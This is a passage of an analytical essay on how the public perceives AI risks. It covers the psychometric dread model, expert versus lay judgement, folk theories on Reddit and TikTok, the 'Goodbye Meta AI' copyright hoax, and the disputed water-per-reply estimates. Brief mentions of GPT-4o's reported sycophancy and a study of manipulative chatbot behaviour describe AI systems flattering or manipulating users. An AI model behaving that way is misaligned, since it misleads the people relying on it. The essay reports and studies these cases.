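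Many sociologists of science regard such proposals as a version of the deficit model, the assumption that people fear a technology because they lack scientific knowledge and would accept it if they were better informed. The model has a poor record. Wynne found that in Cumbria the scientists were wrong about the soil and the farmers had good reasons to distrust them. At Love Canal, the health department answered frightened residents with figures from controlled studies but did not explain them, and Gibbs recalled that the numbers "had no meaning". Kasperson and colleagues doubt that reassurance can effectively counter a frightening message. They add that experts also have cultural biases, which affect their choice of theories, methods and data.

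Defenders can reply that cascades do not depend on public ignorance of science. At Love Canal, a health commissioner, a governor and a president all responded to the alarm. Accordingly, the main remedy Kuran and Sunstein propose is to change how institutions make decisions. But they also propose an official website of risk information to reduce reliance on popular misperceptions, which is close to the approach that critics of the deficit model object to.

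This reply creates a difficulty for the conclusion, because if officials and scientists can join a cascade, so can the experts whose estimates are supposed to correct it. Reliable information of one's own is the best protection. Epidemiologists have it for tobacco because they can count deaths, and Anthropic's engineers had it for Claude Code once they had traced the faults in the software. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe are not based on any such count, and the experts who make them often know one another's opinions. Ranking risks by expert estimate is therefore much more reliable for wrong medical answers, which testers can count, than for human extinction.

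## The view that the public and experts weigh risk differently

Ranking risks by expert estimates works only if everyone means the same thing by "risk". Engineers and economists usually mean expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths or other losses it would cause. Laypeople, on this view, also consider whether the victims chose the risk, who profits from it, whether anyone can stop it and whether it could kill thousands of people at once. A parent who fears fake nude images of schoolchildren more than online fraud may know that fraud is more common.

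Expected loss can leave out things that matter even to one person deciding for herself. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites a study of lung cancer patients who worried as much about dying during surgery as about how far surgery would lengthen their lives. Expected loss also depends on a moral rule, because adding up deaths gives a motorcyclist who accepted the danger the same weight as a child who had no choice. Many people would defend that rule, but expertise in AI or toxicology doesn't give anyone special authority to impose it.

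### Thirty hazards and nine scales

The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein developed what became the psychometric model of risk. Researchers using this model ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, then look for the features that predict how risky people think a hazard is.

*Rating the Risks* (1979) compared how members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a business and professional club, and 15 experts judged the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies. Participants ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while club members ranked it eighth and experts twentieth. The experts saw more risk than laypeople did in X-rays, surgery and swimming, so laypeople were not simply more fearful.

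The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing, while the lay scores followed them only moderately. Participants also estimated how many people each item would kill in an average year and in a disastrous one. Fear of a disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high score and its low death toll.

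All four groups then rated the items on nine scales, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether science understands it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, people usually rated the risks they considered voluntary as well known and controllable too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many related scales, reduced the nine scales to two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. As later studies define them, dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, its effects are delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well.

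The study's best support for the view is that the four groups gave similar ratings on the nine scales, but the experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of these ratings. The experts agreed, for example, that people dread nuclear power and do not choose to face it. But only the risk scores of League members and students could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and deadliness and their estimates of deaths.

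*What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the original 1978 study with a diverse group of Americans and found the order of risks practically unchanged. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025) added newer concerns such as fake news and found the same two dimensions in group averages, but only modest support for them in individuals' answers. The model therefore describes public opinion better than any one person's views.

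Two dimensions may also be too few to describe how people perceive risk. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI, on nine scales. The scales explained about 82% of the variation in perceived risk. Most of that came from a single dimension close to dread, and the second dimension mattered only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth.

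### Where AI harms fall

Few studies have directly measured how people rate AI on these dimensions. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI was the only one that scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven, well below malware and identity theft. The wording may be part of the reason, since the questionnaire described identity theft as a crime and AI as a tool for producing text, images and video. Sokolowska and Rey also found that people see less risk in technologies they consider beneficial.

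Other work takes AI's position for granted. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), for example, calls AI typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability on theoretical grounds. The ratings by Carbone and colleagues are for generative AI as a whole, so the positions of particular harms are inferences from the model's definitions:

| Hazard | Relevant features | Dread | Unknown risk | Basis |
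|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI as a whole | New and unfamiliar | High | High | Ratings in Carbone and colleagues |
| Hiring software that rejects some groups more often | Involuntary, unfairly distributed | Medium | High | Inference |
| Sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren | Involuntary, harms children | High | Fairly low | Inference |
| Humans losing control of a very capable AI system | Uncontrollable, possibly catastrophic | Very high | Very high | Inference |
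| A chatbot that flatters a user into bad decisions | Voluntary use, one victim at a time | Low | High | Inference |

Some of these inferences are shaky. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that for half of the hazards it studied, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension, separate from dread. If AI resembles those hazards, people could resent unavoidable hiring software but not dread it. The nine original scales left out unfairness and harm to children, and the evidence that these matter comes from research on dangers other than AI.

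The model also implies that loss of control should frighten people most. But in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, summarised by the Zurich research initiative DIZH, people worried more about job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. They may think a catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about, which would be a factual judgment.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Fischhoff writes in *Risk*, a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, that few controversies over risk are only about its size. Some are really about who receives the benefits or who holds political power. A useful test is to imagine that both sides accept the same figures. The argument is about facts if that would end it; otherwise, at least part of it is about values, and more evidence will not settle that part.

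A dispute about software that detects AI-written essays can be purely factual. Students might believe that it wrongly accuses one honest writer in ten, while the company says one in a thousand. Testers could run it on 10,000 essays written before chatbots existed. It would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them if the students were right and about ten if the company was, so the result would show who was closer.

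By contrast, some objections to AI caring for children would remain even if the AI were proven accurate and safe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that Japanese respondents opposed AI in child-rearing and personal care because they thought it morally important that humans do this work.

Many disputes about AI are mixed. Suppose a hospital tests software that decides which patients need urgent care. Of 1,000 seriously ill patients, 100 speak little English. Nurses miss 2% of those 100 and 2% of the other patients, or 20 in all. The software misses ten, eight of whom speak little English. It halves total errors but makes patients who speak little English four times as likely to be missed.

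Someone who counts every error equally will choose the software. Another person might think an error is worse when it affects people who already receive poorer care, and give each such error a weight of *w* and every other error a weight of 1. The weighted total is then 2 + 8*w* for the software and 18 + 2*w* for the nurses, so the nurses become the better choice once *w* exceeds about 2.7. Tests can check the error rates, and engineers may find a way to remove the disparity, but no experiment can show whether *w* should be 1 or 3.

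In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found that German experts and laypeople differed in how likely they thought AI developments were and how heavily they weighed risks against benefits.

The most thorough attempt to measure facts and values separately is Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action*, which covers everyday dangers. In the study, 3,000 Americans compared pairs drawn from 100 life-threatening risks. They were asked which risk caused more harm, which was more unfair to its victims, which the government had a greater duty to prevent, and which deserved more public money. The correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But people's views on fairness and government duty explained more of their spending priorities than perceived harm did.

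Respondents gave terrorism the third-highest priority but ranked it only 51st for harm, close to bicycle accidents and tornadoes, so they had not mistaken it for a common cause of death. They ranked it second for unfairness to its victims, after child abuse, and second for government responsibility, after nuclear war.

Even with a correlation of 0.82, people can be very wrong about particular risks. In research that Slovic and colleagues describe, for example, people judged murder to be about as common as death from stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many people. The correlation may also not hold for AI risks. Friedman expects people to be well informed because they consult doctors and know neighbours who have had cancer or car accidents, but few people know which of their neighbours lost a job offer because of a faulty algorithm.

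### Whether there is a general gap

Rowe and Wright (2001) dispute the premise that experts and laypeople judge risk differently. Their review of nine studies, *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, found little evidence for a general difference, or for the belief that experts are more accurate. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and laypeople differed in social and demographic characteristics that are related to how people judge risk.

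Women on average rate many risks higher than men do, so if most of a study's experts are men and most of its laypeople are women, some of the apparent effect of expertise may be an effect of sex. The 1979 study is open to this objection because one of its lay groups came from the League of Women Voters. Its lay groups also disagreed with one another, and the gap between experts and laypeople over nuclear power would have been much smaller if the business club had been the only lay group.

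There was even less evidence on accuracy. In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) found only one earlier study that had tested it, with 15 experts from mixed fields. They then compared insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, with university students. They report that both groups ranked life-threatening events by likelihood quite well.

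Defenders of this view can point to toxicology. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found large differences between toxicologists' and laypeople's views of risk. But toxicologists in industry, universities and government also differed from one another, so where experts work can matter as well as their training. The same could be true of AI researchers, many of whom work for companies that sell AI.

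Friedman's results are a better reply because they do not depend on comparing groups. People who knew that terrorism killed relatively few Americans still gave it high priority, and this pattern held across party, education and other demographics. This shows that laypeople consider more than deaths, but it leaves open whether experts do too, since experts asked about priorities for public spending might also care about fairness. After Rowe and Wright's criticism, the view remains only as a claim about how people judge risk, which may be as true of experts outside their professional work as of anyone else.

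### Whether "different values" can excuse error

Critics also object that an appeal to values can be used to defend any mistaken belief. The dispute over nuclear power, the model's best-known example, was partly about how much harm a reactor accident could do. Almost 40% of respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths. The figures are not quite comparable, because respondents may have included later deaths from cancer.

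Dread rests partly on factual beliefs, such as beliefs about whether a hazard can kill thousands of people at once or whether anyone can control it, and these can be wrong. A parent may dread a school's AI tutor because she believes it secretly records her child at home. If it does not, her dread is based on a mistake, even if her concern for children's privacy is admirable. People may also choose a policy first and then the values to justify it. Friedman concedes that voters may cite fairness or government duty to justify priorities they hold for other reasons.

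Mistakes about risk can be expensive. *Science, Values, & Risk* says that most of the EPA's budget went to hazardous waste because the public considered it the country's most serious environmental threat, although the agency's experts thought other hazards deserved more money.

Slovic and colleagues document many errors by the public and do not claim that it is usually right. Their main reply is that experts make similar errors when they go beyond their data. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did. A review of the Reactor Safety Study likewise concluded that the study had understated its own uncertainty. The 3,300 figure was therefore weaker evidence of public error than it seemed. Undark's *To Sway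 Skeptics, First Listen* (2018) makes a more modest claim, that the public may have legitimate concerns that experts miss, even if it is not more correct than they are.

The objection is hardest to answer when researchers ask only one question. According to Friedman, about half of Americans say they worry that terrorists will kill someone in their family, yet most also say that an attack is unlikely. If a poll asks only how worried people are about AI, a high score could come from an exaggerated estimate of the risk or from a strong moral objection. If researchers ask separately how often a harm occurs and how much it matters, they can check the first answer against evidence. They can also correct a false estimate and ask again to see how much of the concern depended on the error. Any concern that remains is more likely to reflect values.

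## How beliefs about AI harms form and spread online

A belief about an AI harm usually begins with something a person notices or hears from someone else. The person looks for an explanation and may post about it. Other users copy or change the post, and sometimes a celebrity or newspaper passes it on to a much larger audience. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly on different platforms and with different people, so tracing the full path requires combining separate studies.

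### From an experience to an explanation

DeVito and colleagues asked 28 people how they thought Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decided who would see their posts. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, had the participant arrange the cards into a model of the feed, and asked where each idea had come from. Twenty-five participants had drawn on the platform itself, for example by noticing whose posts kept appearing. Half of the 28 had combined such observations with outside sources, mainly the press, friends and partners.

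One participant noticed while still at school that strangers' posts appeared on Facebook when a friend had commented on them. Later a boyfriend, who had got the idea from Reddit, explained that Facebook filtered posts by how often people liked one another's posts, and the participant took this as confirmation. If the interviewers had asked only for the main reason behind the belief, the participant could honestly have cited personal experience.

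Participants who relied only on what they saw on the platform all had above-average internet skills, and those who favoured outside sources all had below-average skills. However, the eight participants who held rigid theories and defended them against the interviewers' challenges also tended to rely on their own observations. Seventeen changed their theories readily, including one who first stated a theory as fact and then called it a guess. All the participants were between 19 and 25 and came from in or around one American university, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

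In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study the same process for chatbots. Participants based their explanations on their own use of chatbots, comparisons with familiar objects, and their understanding of terms such as "machine learning". These sources can easily mislead. For example, someone may take "machine learning" to mean that a chatbot learns from every conversation as it happens, or compare a chatbot to a search engine and assume that it has looked up its answer. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) found four pictures of how chatbots and the services around them work among only 21 interviewees. People rely on such pictures when deciding what to keep private.

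*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that people reasoned about a chatbot as if it had a mind, even though they knew it was a statistical system. They blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves, depending on how they explained the behaviour. Users who blame themselves probably have less reason to warn others, so some real harms may never lead to a public post.

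Explanations of how a platform works also go out of date. DeVito (2021) makes this point in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, which followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks. Someone hiding their sexuality from relatives might tag posts so that Facebook doesn't show them to those relatives. This might work for a month, until Facebook changes its system without telling anyone. The user then has to guess whether anything has changed, what changed, and why. DeVito cites earlier research in which users often treated a change in an algorithm as a decision by the company as a whole. The Claude users who took a drop in quality for a deliberate policy reasoned similarly.

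### From an explanation to a post

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, examined the reasons people give on Reddit for trusting or distrusting generative AI. They collected 197,618 posts from 39 forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Crowdworkers labelled about 3,000 of the posts, and language models then labelled the whole set. About 29% of the posts expressed trust, 28% distrust and 7% both. A model assigned each opinion one of six reasons, and personal experience accounted for most posts in all three groups. Few people cited discussions on social media or the experiences of friends and family.

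According to the model's labels, about two-thirds of the posts that expressed distrust called the technology unreliable, and about 8% attributed harmful intentions to it.

This is good evidence about the reasons people state, but it probably understates how much they influence one another. Someone who reads ten complaints about a chatbot and then catches it in a mistake may write only about the mistake. The forums were also mostly about language models and the companies that make them. They attract heavy users with plenty of experience to report, and people who avoid AI altogether may form their opinions in other ways.

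Posts can also spread a word that changes how people describe their own experiences. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan used "slop" as an insult for lazily made films and other entertainment. After image generators such as DALL·E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022, people began to apply it to AI-generated pictures, and in June 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added a definition that mentions AI. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all containing the phrase "AI slop", to find out what users meant by it.

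Most complaints were about the content itself, such as fused bodies, misspelled signs, cruelty to animals and nonsensical plots. Others blamed platforms for flooding users' feeds. But some users enjoyed the videos, and a few argued that their favourites were too good to count as slop. Li and Banks therefore define slop partly by audiences' disagreement over it. Some users also applied the word to any AI-generated image, however good. A complaint about slop may refer to fake medical advice or to a harmless picture that no human drew, so counting uses of the word is a poor way to measure any particular harm.

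The posts mixed observation with guesswork about causes. Many users had repeatedly pressed "not interested" and still saw slop, and one concluded that the platform's code sent it regardless of settings. Their reports may well be accurate and that explanation wrong. A Facebook vice-president has said that the company's system treats AI-generated content like any other, and a system that simply promotes whatever gets clicks could produce the same feed. Other claims could not have come from watching videos. One user said that making a clip wasted several gallons of water, which resembles the claim that each prompt uses a bottle of it.

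The study has clear limits. Some of the forums exist to collect AI failures, so they attract people who dislike the material or enjoy mocking it. One researcher did the initial coding, and a second checked and reorganised the themes. Only 25 of the coded items concerned wider risks to society, so the study provides much better evidence about people's annoyance with AI than about their fear of it.

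### What TikTok and Reddit leave out

Posts that warn of a harm compete with posts that recommend the technology. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit discussed language models in health care between December 2022 and December 2024. The researchers collected 62,783 items by keyword, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones and label the remaining 21,773 for four kinds of risk.

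TikTok videos and Reddit posts mentioned risks least often. Only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts mentioned that AI might damage relationships between patients and the people who care for them. Almost none explained that a chatbot generates its answers rather than looking them up (0.2% on TikTok and 1.1% on Reddit), though news articles and press releases rarely did so either. By contrast, 78.9% of news articles mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts.

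TikTok and Reddit also had the most discussion of using chatbots for emotional support. About 27% of the TikTok videos and 31% of the Reddit posts concerned therapy, and more than a fifth on each platform concerned companionship. The tone was most positive on TikTok and YouTube, and one video called chatbots "the doctors you can always trust". People who learn about chatbot therapy on TikTok are therefore likely to hear it recommended without any mention of the risks.

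Length may explain part of the gap. The median TikTok video in the study had 228 words and the median YouTube video 3,228, so YouTube speakers had many more chances to mention a risk. If every 100 words had a 4% chance of mentioning one, about 9% of videos with TikTok's median length would do so, compared with 73% of those with YouTube's. Length cannot fully explain the gap, because news articles had a median of only 898 words, which would give 31% on the same assumption. Zhou and colleagues also left out Reddit replies, where other users may have raised objections.

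The finding does not fit well with the idea that social media mainly amplifies fear, at least for AI in health. It is closer to the weakening of risk signals that Kasperson and colleagues describe. But the data end before users complained about GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, and people may talk quite differently about AI when the subject is jobs or art.

The timing of posts also depends on events. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,506 posts from 80 Reddit forums for artists and other creative people, covering April 2022 to February 2025. Most of the discussion was about how to use AI tools, and talk about AI's abilities and ethics surged only around high-profile events. Pessianzadeh and colleagues likewise found peaks in posting around major releases such as GPT-4. A sudden rise in posts about a harm may therefore result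 from a company's announcement, even if the harm is no more common than before.

### "Goodbye Meta AI"

In November 2012, Facebook users were copying a notice that declared copyright over their personal details, illustrations, photos and videos and demanded written consent for any commercial use of them. SiliconANGLE's *Users Hoaxed into Believing Facebook Copyright Statement* (2012) reproduces the text, which relies on the "Berner Convention". The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, writing about a version of the notice, notes that this is apparently a misspelling of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty. That version also invoked the Rome Statute, which deals with war crimes, and warned that anyone who did not publish such a statement at least once was tacitly allowing the use of their photos.

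The notice had no legal effect, because users had accepted Facebook's terms when they signed up. The rumour spread at about the time Facebook announced that it was considering ending users' right to vote on its policies, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Facebook replied that people still owned and controlled what they posted.

Versions of the notice kept returning. It was circulating on Facebook again in March 2024, according to VERA Files' *Circulating text 'preventing Meta from using photos' is OLD HOAX* (2024). Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won't stop Meta AI from using your content* describes another version, in which artists and photographers refused to let Meta or other companies train generative AI on their work. They shared it as an Instagram template, a ready-made post that users can easily add to their own accounts. Digital Watch's *Celebrities fall for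 'Goodbye Meta AI' hoax* traces the best-known version to opposition to Meta's June 2024 announcement that it would train AI on public posts.

Social media users began noticing this version in early September 2024, according to the fact-checking site Lead Stories. It opened with the words "Goodbye Meta AI". Users who shared it declared that an attorney had advised them to do so and that "failure to do so may result in legal consequences", according to TIME, which printed the text. They also claimed that Meta was now a public entity, that all members must therefore post a similar statement, and that anyone who did not post at least once would be agreeing to let Meta use their information and photos. The notice ended by denying Meta and everyone else permission to use the person's data, profile information or photos.

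The threat about not posting "at least once" came almost word for word from the older notice, but an unnamed lawyer had replaced the treaties. The remark about a public entity was probably another leftover, since Facebook first sold shares to the public in 2012.

TIME counted more than 500,000 shares of the post, and Cawthorne (2024), in *Looking at the 'Goodbye Meta AI' hoax*, put the figure above 600,000 by September 27. The actors Julianne Moore and James McAvoy and the former American football player Tom Brady shared it, and Digital Watch says that such celebrities helped it gain momentum. Meta labelled the posts "false information" and linked to an article by Lead Stories. The Quint reports that a Meta spokesperson told the BBC that sharing the story "does not count as a valid form of objection". Some of the corrections were as poorly supported as the post. The singer and drag performer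 Ada Vox told her followers that hackers used such messages to find gullible targets, but TIME gives no evidence for this.

Meta confirmed that it trained its models on public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram, as the users believed, but said that it did not use private messages. El Atillah (2024), in *Sharing the viral 'Goodbye Meta AI' post won't protect your data*, explains that data protection law gave people in the European Union and the United Kingdom the right to object. To do so, they had to fill in a form in their account settings and explain how Meta's use of their data affected them. Meta said that it honoured every European objection, and that it would not use the data of anyone who objected before it began training Llama, its family of language models.

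Most other users had no such right. Gelling (2024), in *Facebook and Instagram are using your posts to train generative AI*, told New Zealanders that they could not opt out. Frustrated users elsewhere had tried a Meta form for requesting data deletion, but a company spokesman told WIRED that it was not an opt-out tool and that Meta did not offer one, according to Pixel Envy's *Meta Says There Is No Way for Users to Opt Out*. The most these users could do was make their accounts private.

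Nobody appears to have tested why a useless notice spread so widely, but it is less surprising given that people did not need to believe in the notice to share it. Suppose a user thought it had a 1% chance of working and would have paid $20 to keep her photos out of Meta's training data. Sharing it was then worth 20 cents to her, while the ten seconds it took, at $20 an hour, cost less than six cents. She could reasonably share it even if she was 99% sure it was worthless. The share count therefore overstates how many people were fooled. Some people may also have shared it simply because their friends had, as in an availability cascade.

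The notice also told readers to copy it and threatened those who did not, which helped it spread more easily than an accurate explanation of European data protection law. Its users also had no way to see it fail. A false theory about how to get more likes eventually stops working, but an Instagram user cannot tell whether Meta has trained a model on a particular photo. Someone who posted the notice in 2012 and saw nothing bad happen could have concluded that it worked.

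Finally, companies say little about what they do with personal data, so an invented rule can sound plausible. In November 2025, Instagram users warned that Gmail had "flipped a dangerous switch" and that 99% of its users had no idea. Krystyna Sikora, a research analyst at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, told PolitiFact that the lack of transparency creates confusion, which can lead to fearmongering and false information. Meta's label may have added to the confusion in 2024. The label was correct that the remedy was false, but users could easily have taken the words "false information" to mean that Meta was not training AI on people's posts.

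### What expert arguments do to public fears

Few people can check for themselves whether AI could cause human extinction, so their beliefs about it depend heavily on what experts and journalists tell them. Some critics worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, who saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

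This is strong evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks, but weaker evidence about politics and the press. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction risk could still displace discrimination from coverage and debate even if readers care no less about discrimination. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of coverage.

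Longer exposure to arguments had a larger effect on newcomers. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, then spoke for 35 minutes with the host, Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Questions from the audience followed. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

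Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not move: 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed where they were. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
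| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, perhaps because they learned something the others already knew, or because they were less able to spot weak arguments. The survey data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

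The audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the results. Soares was both the speaker and one of the study's two authors, so attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group. It also had no later survey, so the effect may have worn off within a week.

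### Whether beliefs rest on experience or repetition

How people form beliefs about an AI harm depends largely on whether they can see it. Users can notice a chatbot's mistakes themselves, which helps explain why personal experience dominates the Reddit posts about trust. Beliefs about risks that users cannot observe, such as their photos being added to a training set or a future human extinction, have to come from other people.

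Even when people notice a fault themselves, they tend to get the explanation for it from others. The participant who had noticed a pattern on Facebook got the explanation from a boyfriend, who had got it from Reddit. Repetition can also change what people notice. Researchers could measure this directly by giving 1,000 people the same chatbot and telling half of them beforehand that users had complained of a recent decline. If that half reported many more faults, the rumour would have caused the extra reports.

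## How accurate popular beliefs about AI harms are

A popular belief can be true or false whether it spreads by repetition or rests on personal experience. Researchers and companies have checked few popular beliefs about AI to see whether the problem exists, how large it is and what causes it. They have looked closely at two, that a chatbot uses a bottle of water for every reply and that Claude has got worse. They examined these two because they were famous, so the results are weak evidence about what share of popular beliefs is true.

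### How thirty replies per bottle became one

The claim about water began with engineers at the University of California, Riverside. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimated how much water OpenAI's model GPT-3 consumes, meaning water that evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres evaporate water to get rid of it. Power stations also evaporate water when they generate the electricity. The calculation is:

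water per reply = energy per reply × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-station water per kWh)

For Microsoft's average American data centre, the researchers used 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for cooling and 3.142 litres per kWh for power stations. They multiplied the power station figure by 1.17 to include electricity the building uses beyond its servers, giving a total of 4.23 litres per kWh. They assumed that a reply of 150 to 300 words took 4 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.004 kWh, so each reply used 16.9 millilitres (ml) of water, of which only 2.2 ml evaporated at the data centre.

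A 500 ml bottle of water would cover about 30 replies. The number varied from about 10 in Washington State to about 70 in Ireland, and the researchers summarised it as roughly 10 to 50.

In September 2024 the Washington Post published an estimate for GPT-4, a larger model, made with Shaolei Ren, one of the four researchers. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) reports the estimate as 519 ml of water for a single 100-word email.

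Almost all of the increase came from the energy assumed per email. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, points out that the new estimate used 140 Wh instead of 4 Wh, which is 35 times as much. Water use in the formula is proportional to energy, so the old factors would give 35 × 16.9 = 592 ml. The published figure is a little lower, perhaps because the 140 Wh already included the overhead. Without the overhead factor, 0.14 kWh × (0.55 + 3.142) comes to 517 ml, almost exactly the newspaper's number.

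The source of the 140 Wh figure is less clear. Masley, an independent researcher and persistent critic of the claim, thinks Ren scaled up the energy use of a much smaller model, Llama-3-70B. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), about 26 times as many as Llama. Masley estimates that Llama uses 5.1 Wh to write an email, and 26 times that is 133 Wh. But according to the leak behind the 1.8 trillion figure, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion parameters at a time, four times as many as Llama.

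Ren, who is better placed than Masley to know, gives a different account. He told Sentient, for *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the figure of 140 Wh per email came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a project that estimates the energy use of AI services. On either account the figure was implausible. GPT-4's servers drew about 10 kilowatts, so one would have had to work on nothing but that email for 50 seconds to use 140 Wh, and real servers handle many requests at once.

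The error therefore began with experts, and a major newspaper printed it. Fortune reported that one email a week would use 27 litres in a year, and the fact-checking site Snopes repeated the claim, according to Masley. Short videos then left out the conditions, and one of the most popular TikToks on the subject concluded that every prompt uses a whole bottle of water. Many people who saw the newspaper's graphic also thought that all the water evaporated in the data centre.

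By late May 2026, Ren no longer endorsed the figure for current use, calling it "time-specific, assumption-based" and saying that nobody should apply it to ChatGPT in general. His newer estimate is close to the 2023 result, at about 15 ml per reply, including roughly 5 ml in the data centre.

Media outlets kept repeating the bottle-of-water estimate after it was corrected. On June 18, Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026) repeated the estimate that a 100-word email uses a bottle. In July, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said that five minutes of chatting with AI uses one bottle, according to IT之家's *聊 5 分钟耗一瓶水，AI 会带来水资源危机吗？* (2026). At 15 ml a reply, a user would need an answer every nine seconds to use a bottle in five minutes.

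The newspaper's 2024 estimate of 140 Wh was probably too high even when it was published. Google reports that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 Wh. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, four months before the newspaper's estimate and about an eighteenth of it. The comparison is rough because Google's Gemini and GPT-4 are different systems, but better technology since 2024 can't account for most of the gap between the newspaper's figure and more recent ones.

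### What the lower figures count

Technology companies publish much smaller water figures than Ren's. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the median Gemini text prompt at 0.26 ml of water, or five drops. The paper multiplies the energy used by Google's AI computers by the company's average cooling water use, 1.15 litres per kWh. The figure leaves out water used by power stations, as Mukherjee (2026) notes in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. It also leaves out model training.

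Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.32 ml of water and 0.34 Wh of energy, but he did not explain what the water figure covered. Together, the figures imply about 0.95 litres per kWh. That is typical of cooling alone and far below the 4.23 litres per kWh that includes water used by power stations, so he probably left power stations out.

| Estimate | Water | What it counts |
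|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 reply, Li and colleagues | 16.9 ml | Cooling and power stations |
| 100-word GPT-4 email, Washington Post and Ren, 2024 | 519 ml | Cooling and power stations |
| Average chatbot reply, Ren, 2026 | About 15 ml | Cooling and power stations |
| Median Gemini text prompt, Elsworth and colleagues | 0.26 ml | Cooling only |
| Average ChatGPT query, Altman, 2025 | 0.3 ml | Not stated, probably cooling only |
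| 400-token reply, Mistral, 2025 | 45 ml | Life-cycle assessment |

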